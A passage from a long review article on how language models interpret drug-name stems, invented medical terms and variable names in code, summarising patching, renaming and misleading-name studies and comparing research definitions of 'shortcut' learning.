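If a single replacement raises that probability a lot, the activation evidently carries information from the stem. In OLMo, which has 32 layers, Mo and colleagues found this effect in two places: at the last token of the drug name, roughly between layers 2 and 10, and at the last token of the whole question, in later layers. The model seems to first combine the stem with its representation of the name, and later pass the result to the position where it produces an answer. Restoring the distinctive part instead of the stem had much less effect. The pattern was the same in Qwen.

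For stem-driven drugs, patching in activations from an invented name with the right stem worked about as well as patching in those from the real name. For whole-name drugs, activations from the real name had a larger effect. These results are useful support for the scores because they come from intervening in the model, not just comparing its answers. The researchers selected cases in which the real name already made a clear difference, so the results describe how the effect works when it occurs, not how common it is.

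To look for a way to control the behaviour, they also paired invented names that shared a stem, one that OLMo had accepted and one it had called non-existent, and trained a single direction in the model's activations to distinguish them. Shifting the activations at layer 8 one way along this direction switched 84% of the strongly accepted names to "non-existent", and shifting them the other way switched 76% of the rejected names to the definition that fits the stem. Shifting them along a random direction had almost no effect.

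Both names in each pair had the same stem, so the direction probably doesn't represent what *-cillin* means. It seems to control how readily the model acts on a stem. Adjusting it might make a medical model more careful, but the researchers tested it only on invented names. A more cautious model may also start rejecting real drugs, as happened when the researchers prompted models to reason first.

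OLMo seems to have learned to respond to stems before it learned about particular drugs, judging from versions saved during training. Tamminen and colleagues suspected the opposite order for fast, automatic reading in people. The comparison is rough, because the two results for OLMo come from different sets of drugs, which may differ in how common they are.

A second patching study, *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), looked at the names of drug classes instead of drugs. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues gave two Llama-based models questions such as which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor, then swapped in activations from a question about another class. The first ten layers again mattered most, but the strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the class name rather than the last one. The two studies patched different kinds of words, so their findings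 about position do not necessarily conflict.

Khwaja and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell opposite classes apart from the activations. The classifiers were almost perfect when given the summed activations of all the tokens in a class name, even before the first layer. But the class names contain different words, so a classifier could separate them without knowing anything about drugs, and the result doesn't show that the model knows pharmacology that early.

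### Rules or resemblance

A model could extend *-cillin* to a new name by applying a learned rule that names with this ending belong to penicillins, or by comparing the new name with similar names it has stored. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues investigated which method models use for ordinary English in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025). They gave invented adjectives to GPT-J, an older model, and looked at whether it turned them into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*.

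Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity*, as in *availability*, and those in *-ish* nearly always take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, so a rule and a comparison with stored words predict the same answer. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either suffix, and for these, comparison with stored words predicted GPT-J's choices better than rules did. How often particular words appeared in the model's training text also influenced its choices.

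Hofmann and colleagues studied which ending a model adds, not what it infers from one. But if models treat drug names the same way, that would help explain why OLMo slid from antazoline to naphazoline. Applying WHO's rule for *-azoline* gives a reader a definition with two possibilities, whereas thinking of the most similar familiar drug gives them a specific drug with all its properties.

### Invented words without a stem

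Models also accept invented medical words that have no official stem. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote descriptions of fictional patients, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* quotes one of the invented terms, "renal stormblood rebound echo". According to Medical Economics (2025), six models elaborated on the invented term in 50% to 82.7% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 53%, and adding a one-line caution to the prompt reduced this to 23%.

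No naming rule applies to such phrases, so the models must have been responding to something else, and the obvious candidate is the setting. A doctor's note rarely mentions a test that doesn't exist, so a reader who sees an unfamiliar one will normally assume that the doctor knows what it is. The large effect of a single line of caution supports this explanation, because the line changes what the model should expect from the note without changing the invented term.

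Drug names can also gain credibility from their context. In *Drug or Pokémon?* (2026), Henry, Smith and colleagues tested models with medication lists that included the names of Pokémon, the creatures in Nintendo's games, and models mistook such names for real drugs. This is why Mo and colleagues needed nonsense names. Without *dimiglimto* as a comparison, nobody could tell how much of the trust in *dimicillin* came from *-cillin* and how much from a question worded as if the drug existed.

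Interpreting a Pokémon's name as a drug can also be correct. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) took 80 tweets in which words such as "smack" or "lean" referred to opioids and 80 in which they did not, and replaced these words with Pokémon names. The study used these names because they resemble new slang, which people also form by blending or altering existing words. To keep up with slang, a model has to recognise from the rest of the tweet when an unfamiliar word stands for a drug. The same inference from context to meaning fails in a medication list, where a wrong guess could affect a patient.

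A study of 20 models in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, found that models commonly accepted fabricated medical information, but that larger ones tended to accept less of it. In the multiple-choice test by Mo and colleagues, however, the larger models drew more conclusions from stems. The two results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that drawing conclusions from stems is not simply gullibility.

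### Swapping one real name for another

An earlier study used only real drugs. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in questions from two standard medical tests to create a dataset called RABBITS. The right answers stayed the same because both names refer to the same drug, as *Tylenol* and *acetaminophen* do, but the models' scores fell by between 1% and 10%.

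Replacing a generic name with a brand name removes its stem, so a model that had relied on *-olol* would lose its clue. But the researchers pointed to another possible cause, having found that public training datasets contain substantial amounts of the test questions. A model may have remembered a question in its original wording and done worse on the new version. Some brand names may also be less familiar. RABBITS can't separate these explanations, but swapping the two parts of a name, as Mo and colleagues later did, at least isolates the stem.

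A model that can match two names for the same drug may still fail to use that information. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) used drugs from RABBITS to make illogical requests, such as telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, which is the same drug, has new side effects. The models often complied even though they could match the names. A wrong answer about a drug therefore does not always mean that the model misread its name.

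Names that follow no strict rule are a harder test. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), Li, Cai and colleagues asked eight older models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Compound Danshen Tablets contain the herb danshen, but New Snow Tablets contain no snow. The models tended to read the names literally, and GPT-3.5 sometimes listed only the herb in the name. Danshen was correct but incomplete, since the models were asked for all the ingredients.

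The models relied on more than names. One included liquorice in 153 of its 220 answers, though only 55 of the medicines contain it. Giving a small general-purpose model the relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia raised its accuracy at checking ingredient lists from around 50% to 82%. Half of the lists were wrong, so guessing would also have scored about 50%.

### Newer models and brand names

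Models from later in 2026 still get generic names wrong when they have to supply them. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. The models also had to give each drug's generic name, which was never printed on the prescription. Most of the fabrications about medicines were wrong generic names for drugs that were on the prescription, and fewer were entirely made-up drugs. GPT-5.6 produced 600 fabrications about medicines, or about one per run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 530.

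Stems don't help a model match a brand to its generic name, because the model has to identify the substance in the brand before it can give the correct name. Stems can even make a wrong answer harder to notice. If a model wrongly gives a generic name ending in *-olol* for a branded painkiller, a nurse who knows the stem will correctly infer that the name belongs to a beta blocker but will be wrong about what the patient is taking.

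## Names of variables and functions in computer programs

A program gives the same results whatever names its variables and functions have, as long as each name stays consistent. Programmers choose names mainly to help people who will read the code later. The following function, for instance, could belong to an online shop that works out postage in pounds from a parcel's weight in kilograms:

```python
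def shipping_cost(weight):
    cost = 4
    if weight > 2:
        cost = cost + 3 * (weight - 2)
    return cost
```

For a weight of 5, the cost starts at 4. Since 5 is more than 2, the function adds 3 × (5 − 2) = 9 and returns 13. It would still return 13 if a programmer replaced the names with meaningless or false ones.

| Names | What does it return for 5? | What should a reader conclude about its purpose? |
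|---|---|---|
| Apt: `shipping_cost`, `weight`, `cost` | 13 | It probably prices parcels by weight |
| Meaningless: `f`, `a`, `b` | 13 | Unclear, though it looks like some kind of charge |
| False: `parking_fee`, `hours`, `fee` | 13 | It probably prices parking, which is wrong |

A reader can work out what a function returns from its code, so the names add no evidence about it. The code doesn't show the function's purpose, because the same arithmetic could apply to parcels or parked cars, so it is reasonable to infer the purpose from the names. Someone misled by the name `parking_fee` has reasoned as well as someone who trusted the stem in *iniparib*. But a reader should reject a name such as `average_weight` if the code plainly doesn't calculate an average.

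Renaming a variable or function can change what a program does in a few cases, such as when the program looks up a function by name while running. Researchers who rename them for experiments therefore usually run the code again to check that it gives the same results.

### Nobody checks the names

Programming languages restrict which characters a name may contain, but not what it may suggest. *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) notes that Java's conventions ask for names that are "short yet meaningful", and that most such guidelines deal with style, such as capitalization. No authority polices bad names, though a colleague who reviews the code may object to one.

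Names also go out of date. If the shop started charging by distance, a programmer could pass the distance to `shipping_cost` and forget to rename its `weight` parameter. The program would run without an error message, and the next reader would think that heavy parcels cost more to ship.

Even careful programmers choose different names for the same thing. Avidan and Feitelson cite an older study in which two people favoured the same term for something less than 20% of the time, and *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) found similar variety in code. Searching a program by name therefore misses much of the relevant code. For example, a search for "shipping" will miss a function called `postage`.

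Programmers rely on names. In large open-source projects, names make up about two thirds of the characters in the code, and *How Developers Choose Names* cites a study in which experienced developers preferred to rely on names rather than comments. Even a single-letter name can be informative. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues extracted names from 1,000 popular projects and found several single-letter names in wide use. Many programmers will recognise `i` as a loop counter.

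### Experiments on programmers

Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers at an Israeli company to explain six functions from popular Java libraries. The researchers hid each function's name. One group saw the original variable names from the start, while the other first saw single letters (`a`, `b`, `c`) and then received the original names in two steps. The table shows how long participants took to answer.

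| Function | Original names | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 minutes, two of four wrong | 8–12 minutes, all right |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one wrong, one gave up | similar times, all right |

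The original names clearly helped with the first three functions but misled people in `replaceChars`. That function replaces individual characters, but the variable names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` led participants to think it replaces one whole piece of text with another. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "string", the usual term for a piece of text) holds a number.

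The researchers conclude that bad names can be worse than meaningless ones, but the evidence is weak because each group had only a handful of people. The second group also saw the misleading names eventually, and for `replaceChars` they needed no more than the first set of names to find the answer. They may have done better because they had studied the code before they saw the names. If so, the result is a reason to read the code first rather than to use worse names.

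The researchers had not chosen these functions for their bad names, and were surprised to find problems in half of them. Six functions are too few to estimate how common bad names are, but these came from widely used libraries whose developers presumably meant to be helpful.

Larger experiments confirm that good names help when people need to understand the code. According to *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers found errors in a program's logic about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The names made no difference when the developers looked for syntax errors, which they could find without understanding the code. In another experiment, described in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), professional developers found defects faster when names were whole words instead of letters or abbreviations.

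Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested whether names matter when people predict a program's output. They gave 50 computer science students short Python and JavaScript functions, each with a specific input. The students predicted 40.5% of the outputs correctly with the original variable names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. With about 120 answers per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Rearranging the order of the code while keeping the original names lowered accuracy more, to 34.2%.

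The students took about 140 seconds per question with the original code, and about a minute longer with any of the altered versions. The names therefore seem to have saved time without much affecting the answers. But even the original code had a neutral function name, `myFunct`, so the students never saw what might have been the most helpful name.

### Why evaluators rename code

Researchers test language models on programs with renamed variables and functions because renaming doesn't change what a program does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that understands a program's intent should do equally well after renaming, so a large drop in its score would show that it relies too much on surface cues. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) add the practical reason that models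 also have to read code with poor, missing or deliberately misleading names. A model that checks code for security holes shouldn't approve a function just because an attacker called it `check_password`.

The reply is that renaming preserves what a program does but can remove evidence of what it is for. However well a model understands code, it can't infer from `f(a)` alone that a program handles parcels. Le and colleagues partly accept this, describing names as a separate channel that conveys the programmer's intent. They expect removing names to affect mainly questions about intent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in performance alone doesn't show whether a model relied too much on names or lost useful information.

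The evaluators' argument is much stronger for questions about output. The code determines what `f(5)` returns, so a model that answers correctly only when the names are helpful has some weakness, though not necessarily that of relying too heavily on names.

### Asking models what code is for

*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT could explain solutions to programming puzzles but could not usefully review them after the researchers renamed everything. They also inserted dummy code, so the renaming may not have been the only cause.

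Le and colleagues changed only the names. They asked four models to summarise code from ClassEval, which resembles ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming contest problems. GPT-4o, one of the four, scored every summary, including its own, out of 100 against a reference. The ClassEval scores below are for summaries of whole classes, which are groups of related functions and data.

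| Model | ClassEval: original | ClassEval: renamed | LiveCodeBench: original | LiveCodeBench: renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The drops were much larger on ClassEval than on LiveCodeBench. Variable names are typically about eight characters long in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench, so renaming removed less information from the LiveCodeBench programs. These are contest programs, which also tend to use well-known algorithms that a reader can recognise from the steps.

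In one example, GPT-4o correctly described a class as a Minesweeper game. After the renaming, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and didn't mention a game. The second summary is less useful, but describing what code does is sensible when its purpose is unclear.

Lost information can't fully explain the drops in score. The same names were hidden from all four models on ClassEval, but GPT-4o's score fell by 29 points and DeepSeek V3's by only 11. DeepSeek evidently worked out more of the code's purpose from the remaining code, as an expert might recognise Minesweeper from a grid in which each cell holds a count of its neighbours. The gap between the models is therefore better evidence of a weakness in GPT-4o than GPT-4o's drop alone.

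A reader can also look at the rest of the program. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested how well three models could recover names that software had scrambled in 175,864 functions. The models proposed the most suitable names when they also saw a function's class and the functions linked to it by a direct call. Someone puzzled by `f(a)` could likewise check whether the shop's checkout page uses it.

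False names make a more revealing test than missing ones. Shen and colleagues took names from one piece of code and put them into another, then asked models to choose between descriptions of the two. If the code originally sorted a list but now had names from a program that sends emails, the model had to choose between sorting and emails. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | False names |
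|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so the remaining code contained enough information to choose correctly. Given the same code with false names, they chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. This is a fault, because the models relied on the names over better evidence that they were able to use. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

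When the models wrote their own summaries of code with false names, their wording shifted towards the false meaning but stayed closer to the right one. Shen and colleagues tried different prompts and further training to reduce the effect, but it persisted.

The same researchers also asked models to complete unfinished functions, but these results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passed the tests for 86.2% of functions with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with false names. The high score with placeholders suggests that the model could usually work out what to write from the existing code. But a programmer completing a function called `parking_fee` might reasonably make it calculate a parking fee, and the researchers would have marked that as wrong if the name was false.

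### Asking models what code outputs

Le and colleagues also asked the four models to predict the output of 37 difficult ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench programs. They tried four kinds of new names: placeholders, strings of characters that look almost the same, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour. Averaging the results over the four models gives these percentages of correct predictions:

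| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Lookalike strings | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from unrelated fields | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading names | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Lookalike strings did the most harm in both collections, probably because the models confused one variable with another. People would also make mistakes if all the variable names were slightly different rows of similar characters. Misleading names did the least harm on LiveCodeBench, although they should have done the most if the models were guessing outputs from what the names mean. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing track of the variables rather than from relying on what their names mean.

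The researchers suspected that the original names also helped models remember answers from their training data. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the old output. A model that does this can't have worked through the program correctly. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, five times with lookalike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so nine, five and three times, and DeepSeek V3 never did.

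A model that works through a program step by step can still benefit from good names. One LiveCodeBench function is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, so its output should read the same in both directions. If the model gets "abca", it must have made a mistake and can try again. Removing the name removes this check, which matters more for a model that makes frequent mistakes. A modest drop in accuracy when names are removed is then a sign of imperfect tracing, and using the name was sound reasoning.

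Results from models with time to reason support this explanation. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 17 models answer immediately, without working through the steps. Replacing names with placeholders lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points on CRUXEval, a set of short programs whose functions already had the uninformative name `f`, and by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, whose functions had meaningful names. When they also rewrote conditions and inserted useless code, the average losses grew to 13.2 and 15.5 points. They tested three models built to reason at length on the same combination of changes, and none lost more than 1.8 points on either set.

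*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that explained a program mainly by recognising the name `binomialCoefficient`, which refers to a standard formula for counting combinations. After the researchers removed the name and cluttered the code, the model started to trace the program step by step.

A newer model's large drop in accuracy after renaming had little to do with names. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) replaced the names in CRUXEval with common names from other projects. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.2% to 98.4% and GPT-5 Nano's from 97.2% to 93.9%. But changing only the inputs also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 79.6%, and adding instructions about data types and errors to the prompt lowered it to 76.2% even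 with the original programs and inputs.

So almost any change lowered GPT-5.2's score to between 75% and 80%. The model may have scored 99% because it had seen the test in its usual form, though the study didn't check this. The researchers also used default settings, so the model may have reasoned less than it could have. Someone who saw only the result for renamed code would probably have attributed the drop to the names.

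Misleading names can reduce a model's accuracy even when meaningless names do not. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave seven small models the same 20 functions that the students had seen. The best model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted 63.8% of the outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. With misleading names, its accuracy fell from 58% to 38% on the JavaScript functions but only from 70% to 65% on the Python ones. Each language had only ten functions, so a few unusual ones could account for this difference.

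The model did just as well without meaningful names, so its 12-point loss with misleading names shows a fault. But the fault may be distraction rather than a mistaken inference. The misleading names came from other code and were chosen at random. A function for a number sequence, for example, became `smoothArea`, and nobody could infer a particular output from that name.

The students' accuracy barely changed with the misleading names, and the most experienced students did better with them, scoring 55.6% compared with 40.5% on the original code. The researchers take this as a sign that experts reason from the structure of the code. That may be true, but the figure comes from only about 30 answers.

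Shen and colleagues found that false names had almost no effect on a simpler task. They asked three models to identify a variable's data type, such as number or text, in 317 cases where the nearby code made it clear. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a false name changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points in either direction, and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher with false names (84.9%) than with the original ones (82.6%). However, the researchers changed only one name in each program, so the models had far fewer false clues to ignore than when every name was wrong.

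## What evaluators call a shortcut, and how to test for one

Some researchers rename variables and others invent drug names to test models for shortcuts, but "shortcut" has several definitions. Under some, a model that infers from the stem -olol that a drug is a beta blocker is always taking a shortcut, while under others it depends on which drug names the model will encounter.

### Rules that fail on different data

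*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Most later definitions build on this one. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to use their position instead of their appearance.

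Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data they collected, which cannot reveal this kind of mistake. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake news detectors. If an article's length happens to correlate with its label, it does so in both the training and test data, and a model that only measures length will do well on both.

The network had no way to learn from the pictures that shape mattered more than position. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and they say a good test should have a well-defined one. Tests on drug names often don't. Reading the stem of *landiolol* is the intended solution if the question is which class the drug belongs to, because WHO created stems to show class, but it is a shortcut if the question is meant to test what a model has learned about landiolol in particular.

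It is also unclear which data should count as different. The -olol rule will work on next year's generic names, because WHO will apply the same rule to them. It would fail on invented names, but so would any other method of assigning them a class.

### Cues that predict the answer too well

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) are much stricter. In *Competency Problems*, they argue that in complex language tasks, any correlation between the right answer and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader knows the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. In a proper test of understanding, each word should therefore appear equally often with every answer.

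They also show how easily data can depart from this ideal. Suppose that "amazing" starts out equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the person collecting them rejects a share *r* of the negative reviews that contain it and draws new ones instead. Of the collected reviews with the word, a share 1/(2 − *r*) will then be positive. If the person rejects half, that share is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't remove the bias.

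To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. With *n* examples that contain the feature, a share $\hat{p}$ of them with a given answer, and an expected share $p_0$, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a yes-or-no test asks whether drugs are beta blockers, and half of the right answers are "yes". In the 2013 stem book, 97 of the 98 names ending in -olol fit the definition. For these names, *z* is about 9.7, and anything above about 2.3 is significant at the 1% level. By this measure, the most reliable ending is therefore also one of the worst shortcuts.

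But Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language understanding, and a list of drug classes doesn't test that. They also make an exception for cues that almost determine the answer alone. In sentences with "have" and a phrase starting with "of", for example, the phrase nearly always belongs to the noun rather than the verb, so they don't count this pattern as an artifact. They also accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately.

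Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, use the word in a milder sense, for a simple rule with surprisingly high accuracy. Such a rule is a problem only if it doesn't hold for the data the test is meant to represent. Their software found one group of phrases, including "10 / 10" and "highly recommended", in 486 film reviews, of which 98.8% were positive. Someone who wants to know whether a reviewer liked a film should look at the rating. Like a rating, a drug stem records the judgment of someone who had the relevant information.

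### Correlation and cause

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied to Gardner and colleagues that nearly every word correlates with the answer to some degree, so correlation alone cannot identify the harmful cues. If most reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be more common in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. Only "pizza" is therefore spurious in the causal sense, and a model that relies on it will make mistakes on reviews by people who dislike pizza.

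A drug's action determines the stem in its name. If landiolol had blocked a different receptor, its developers would have reported that, and the experts would have chosen another stem. Eisenstein allows for tasks in which the answer causes the text. For these, the test is whether changing the answer would change the text, and the stem passes. The stem may still look like "pizza", because landiolol would slow the heart even if WHO renamed it. But a nurse is right to read a thermometer even though warming it doesn't give the patient a fever, and the stem is evidence in the same way.

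Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without knowledge of the subject. For drug names, the relevant knowledge is that WHO enforces a naming rule. A statistician who saw only the names and classes could not tell whether the -olol pattern was accidental.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that are irrelevant to a sentence's meaning from cues that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. Researchers had often treated the two as one. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with another director's name, so a model should ignore the name. A model that ignored the word "not" would misread the sentence, even though that word doesn't determine the meaning by itself.

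They express the difference with two probabilities. Write $f$ if a text has the feature and $\bar f$ if it has something else in that place, $y$ for the answer in question and $\bar y$ for any other answer, and $c$ for the rest of the text. $Y_f$ is the right answer the text would have if somebody put the feature in, and $Y_{\bar f}$ is the right answer it would have if somebody replaced the feature. The *probability of necessity* is

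$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{\bar f} = \bar y \mid f, y, c\big)$$

and the *probability of sufficiency* is

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_f = y \mid \bar f, \bar y, c\big)$$

You estimate a feature's necessity by changing it in a text that has both the feature and the answer, and seeing how often the answer changes. You estimate its sufficiency by adding it to a text that has neither, and seeing how often the answer appears. Joshi and colleagues average both over many texts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency. The director's name is low on both, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency.

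The result for a drug stem depends on what the right answer is supposed to record:

| The right answer records | If you change the ending of *landiolol* | If you put -olol on another drug's name | The stem is |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the substance does in the body | nothing changes (PN near 0) | nothing changes (PS near 0) | irrelevant, like the director |
| the class of the real drug with that name, if there is one | the name no longer refers to a drug (PN near 1) | usually no such drug exists (PS near 0) | necessary but not sufficient, like "not" |
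| the class that WHO's rule assigns to such a name | the class changes (PN near 1) | the class becomes "beta blocker" (PS near 1) | not spurious |

*What's in a Name?* counted "non-existent drug" as the right answer for *dimicillin*, so it scored its multiple-choice answers by the middle row. The models often answered as if the bottom row applied. The question "What is dimicillin?" doesn't make clear which row the evaluator has in mind.

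Necessary cues are also hard to test. To find out whether a model relies on "not" alone, an evaluator has to keep that word and change others, and the changes can introduce difficulties of their own. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. If the two share most of their words, the second usually does follow, but "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". They tested two older language models on two sets of sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow:

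| Model | Correct on HANS, a purpose-built test set | Correct on pairs from an ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on shared words when tested on HANS, but shows little sign of this on the other set. Joshi and colleagues note that HANS contains passives and words such as "probably" in constructions that were rare in the models' training examples, so some of the wrong answers may come from unfamiliar grammar. Tests with invented drugs can also combine two difficulties, because a model has to avoid relying on the stem and recognise that the drug doesn't exist.

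### What holds when people use the model

Some recent definitions compare the training data with the conditions of actual use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. Writing ⫫ for "is independent of", they require that

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\!\perp\!\!\!\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training,} \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp\!\!\!\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in use.}$$

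During training, the spurious part helps predict the answer *y* even when the core part is already known, but it no longer helps when the model is in use. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part.

If we treat what the model knows about a particular drug as the core part, the ending of the drug's name is not spurious among real generic drugs. When the model lacks that knowledge, the ending -olol still raises the chance that the drug is a beta blocker from about 1% to 99%. The ending adds nothing for a drug the model knows well, but it does no harm.

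Now suppose that a test contains only invented names. The right answer is always "non-existent drug", so it is independent of the name's ending. By this definition -olol has become a shortcut, although the model is the same and only the list of names has changed. An evaluator who wants to apply this verdict to a hospital's software would need to know how often its users type names that don't belong to any drug.

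Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut only in relation to another feature. They compare the model's errors on pairs of examples where the two features disagree. An advantage is that evaluators must name the evidence the model should have preferred, such as a laboratory result over the stem in *iniparib*. However, they also prove that if some feature always gives the right answer, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature, so finding a shortcut in an imperfect model is unsurprising.

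*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) counts a more specific kind of error in robots whose training data pairs each scene with a particular task. The test combines familiar scenes with different instructions, and the "shortcut rate" is the share of attempts in which the robot tries to do the task the scene suggests instead of following the instruction. The rate excludes other failures, such as following the instruction but dropping the cup. Evaluators of drug questions could likewise count only the wrong answers that match the stem, which would exclude errors that come from simply not knowing the answer.

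Several of these definitions depend on what the evaluator wants. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of waterbirds, which are usually pictured in front of water. If a model should recognise the birds by their bodies, the background is spurious, but if it should sort them by habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious. According to the survey, even a perfect correlation can be spurious for a given task. Reading -olol is a good way to find a drug's class, since its predictive value is 99%, but a test of medical knowledge shouldn't necessarily reward it.

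### When the quicker route may be the better one

A model can sometimes reach an answer in two ways, and the one that looks more careful isn't clearly better. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models could have compared their own figures, but their choices often contradicted those figures.

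Three surface cues influenced the choices: which item came first in the question, how popular each item was, and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". Order mattered most. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often.

The models relied on these cues more when their figures were far from the truth or varied with the wording of the question. This pattern was clearest in the largest models. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that using other cues may be rational when numerical knowledge is so noisy. Popularity is a sensible clue, since many people have heard of Mount Everest because it is the highest mountain, but the order of the items carries no information about their size.

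The defence is also weak because the models' figures gave the right ranking more often than their choices did. When a model's choice and its figures conflict, exactly one is right, provided the two items differ in size. The figures must therefore have been right in most of these conflicts. Falling back on popularity may still have helped when the figures were noisiest, but the models clearly did it too often.

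In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat shortcuts as a skill. A person with number sense might work out 98 × 14 as 100 × 14 − 2 × 14 = 1,372. They tested five models on 4,800 problems, some of which allow a shortcut like this. With ordinary step-by-step prompts, the models used shortcuts in only 20% to 39% of their answers to suitable four-digit problems. When the prompt encouraged number sense, the share rose to between 68% and 86%. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by as much as 15 percentage points, but the two smallest models didn't benefit.

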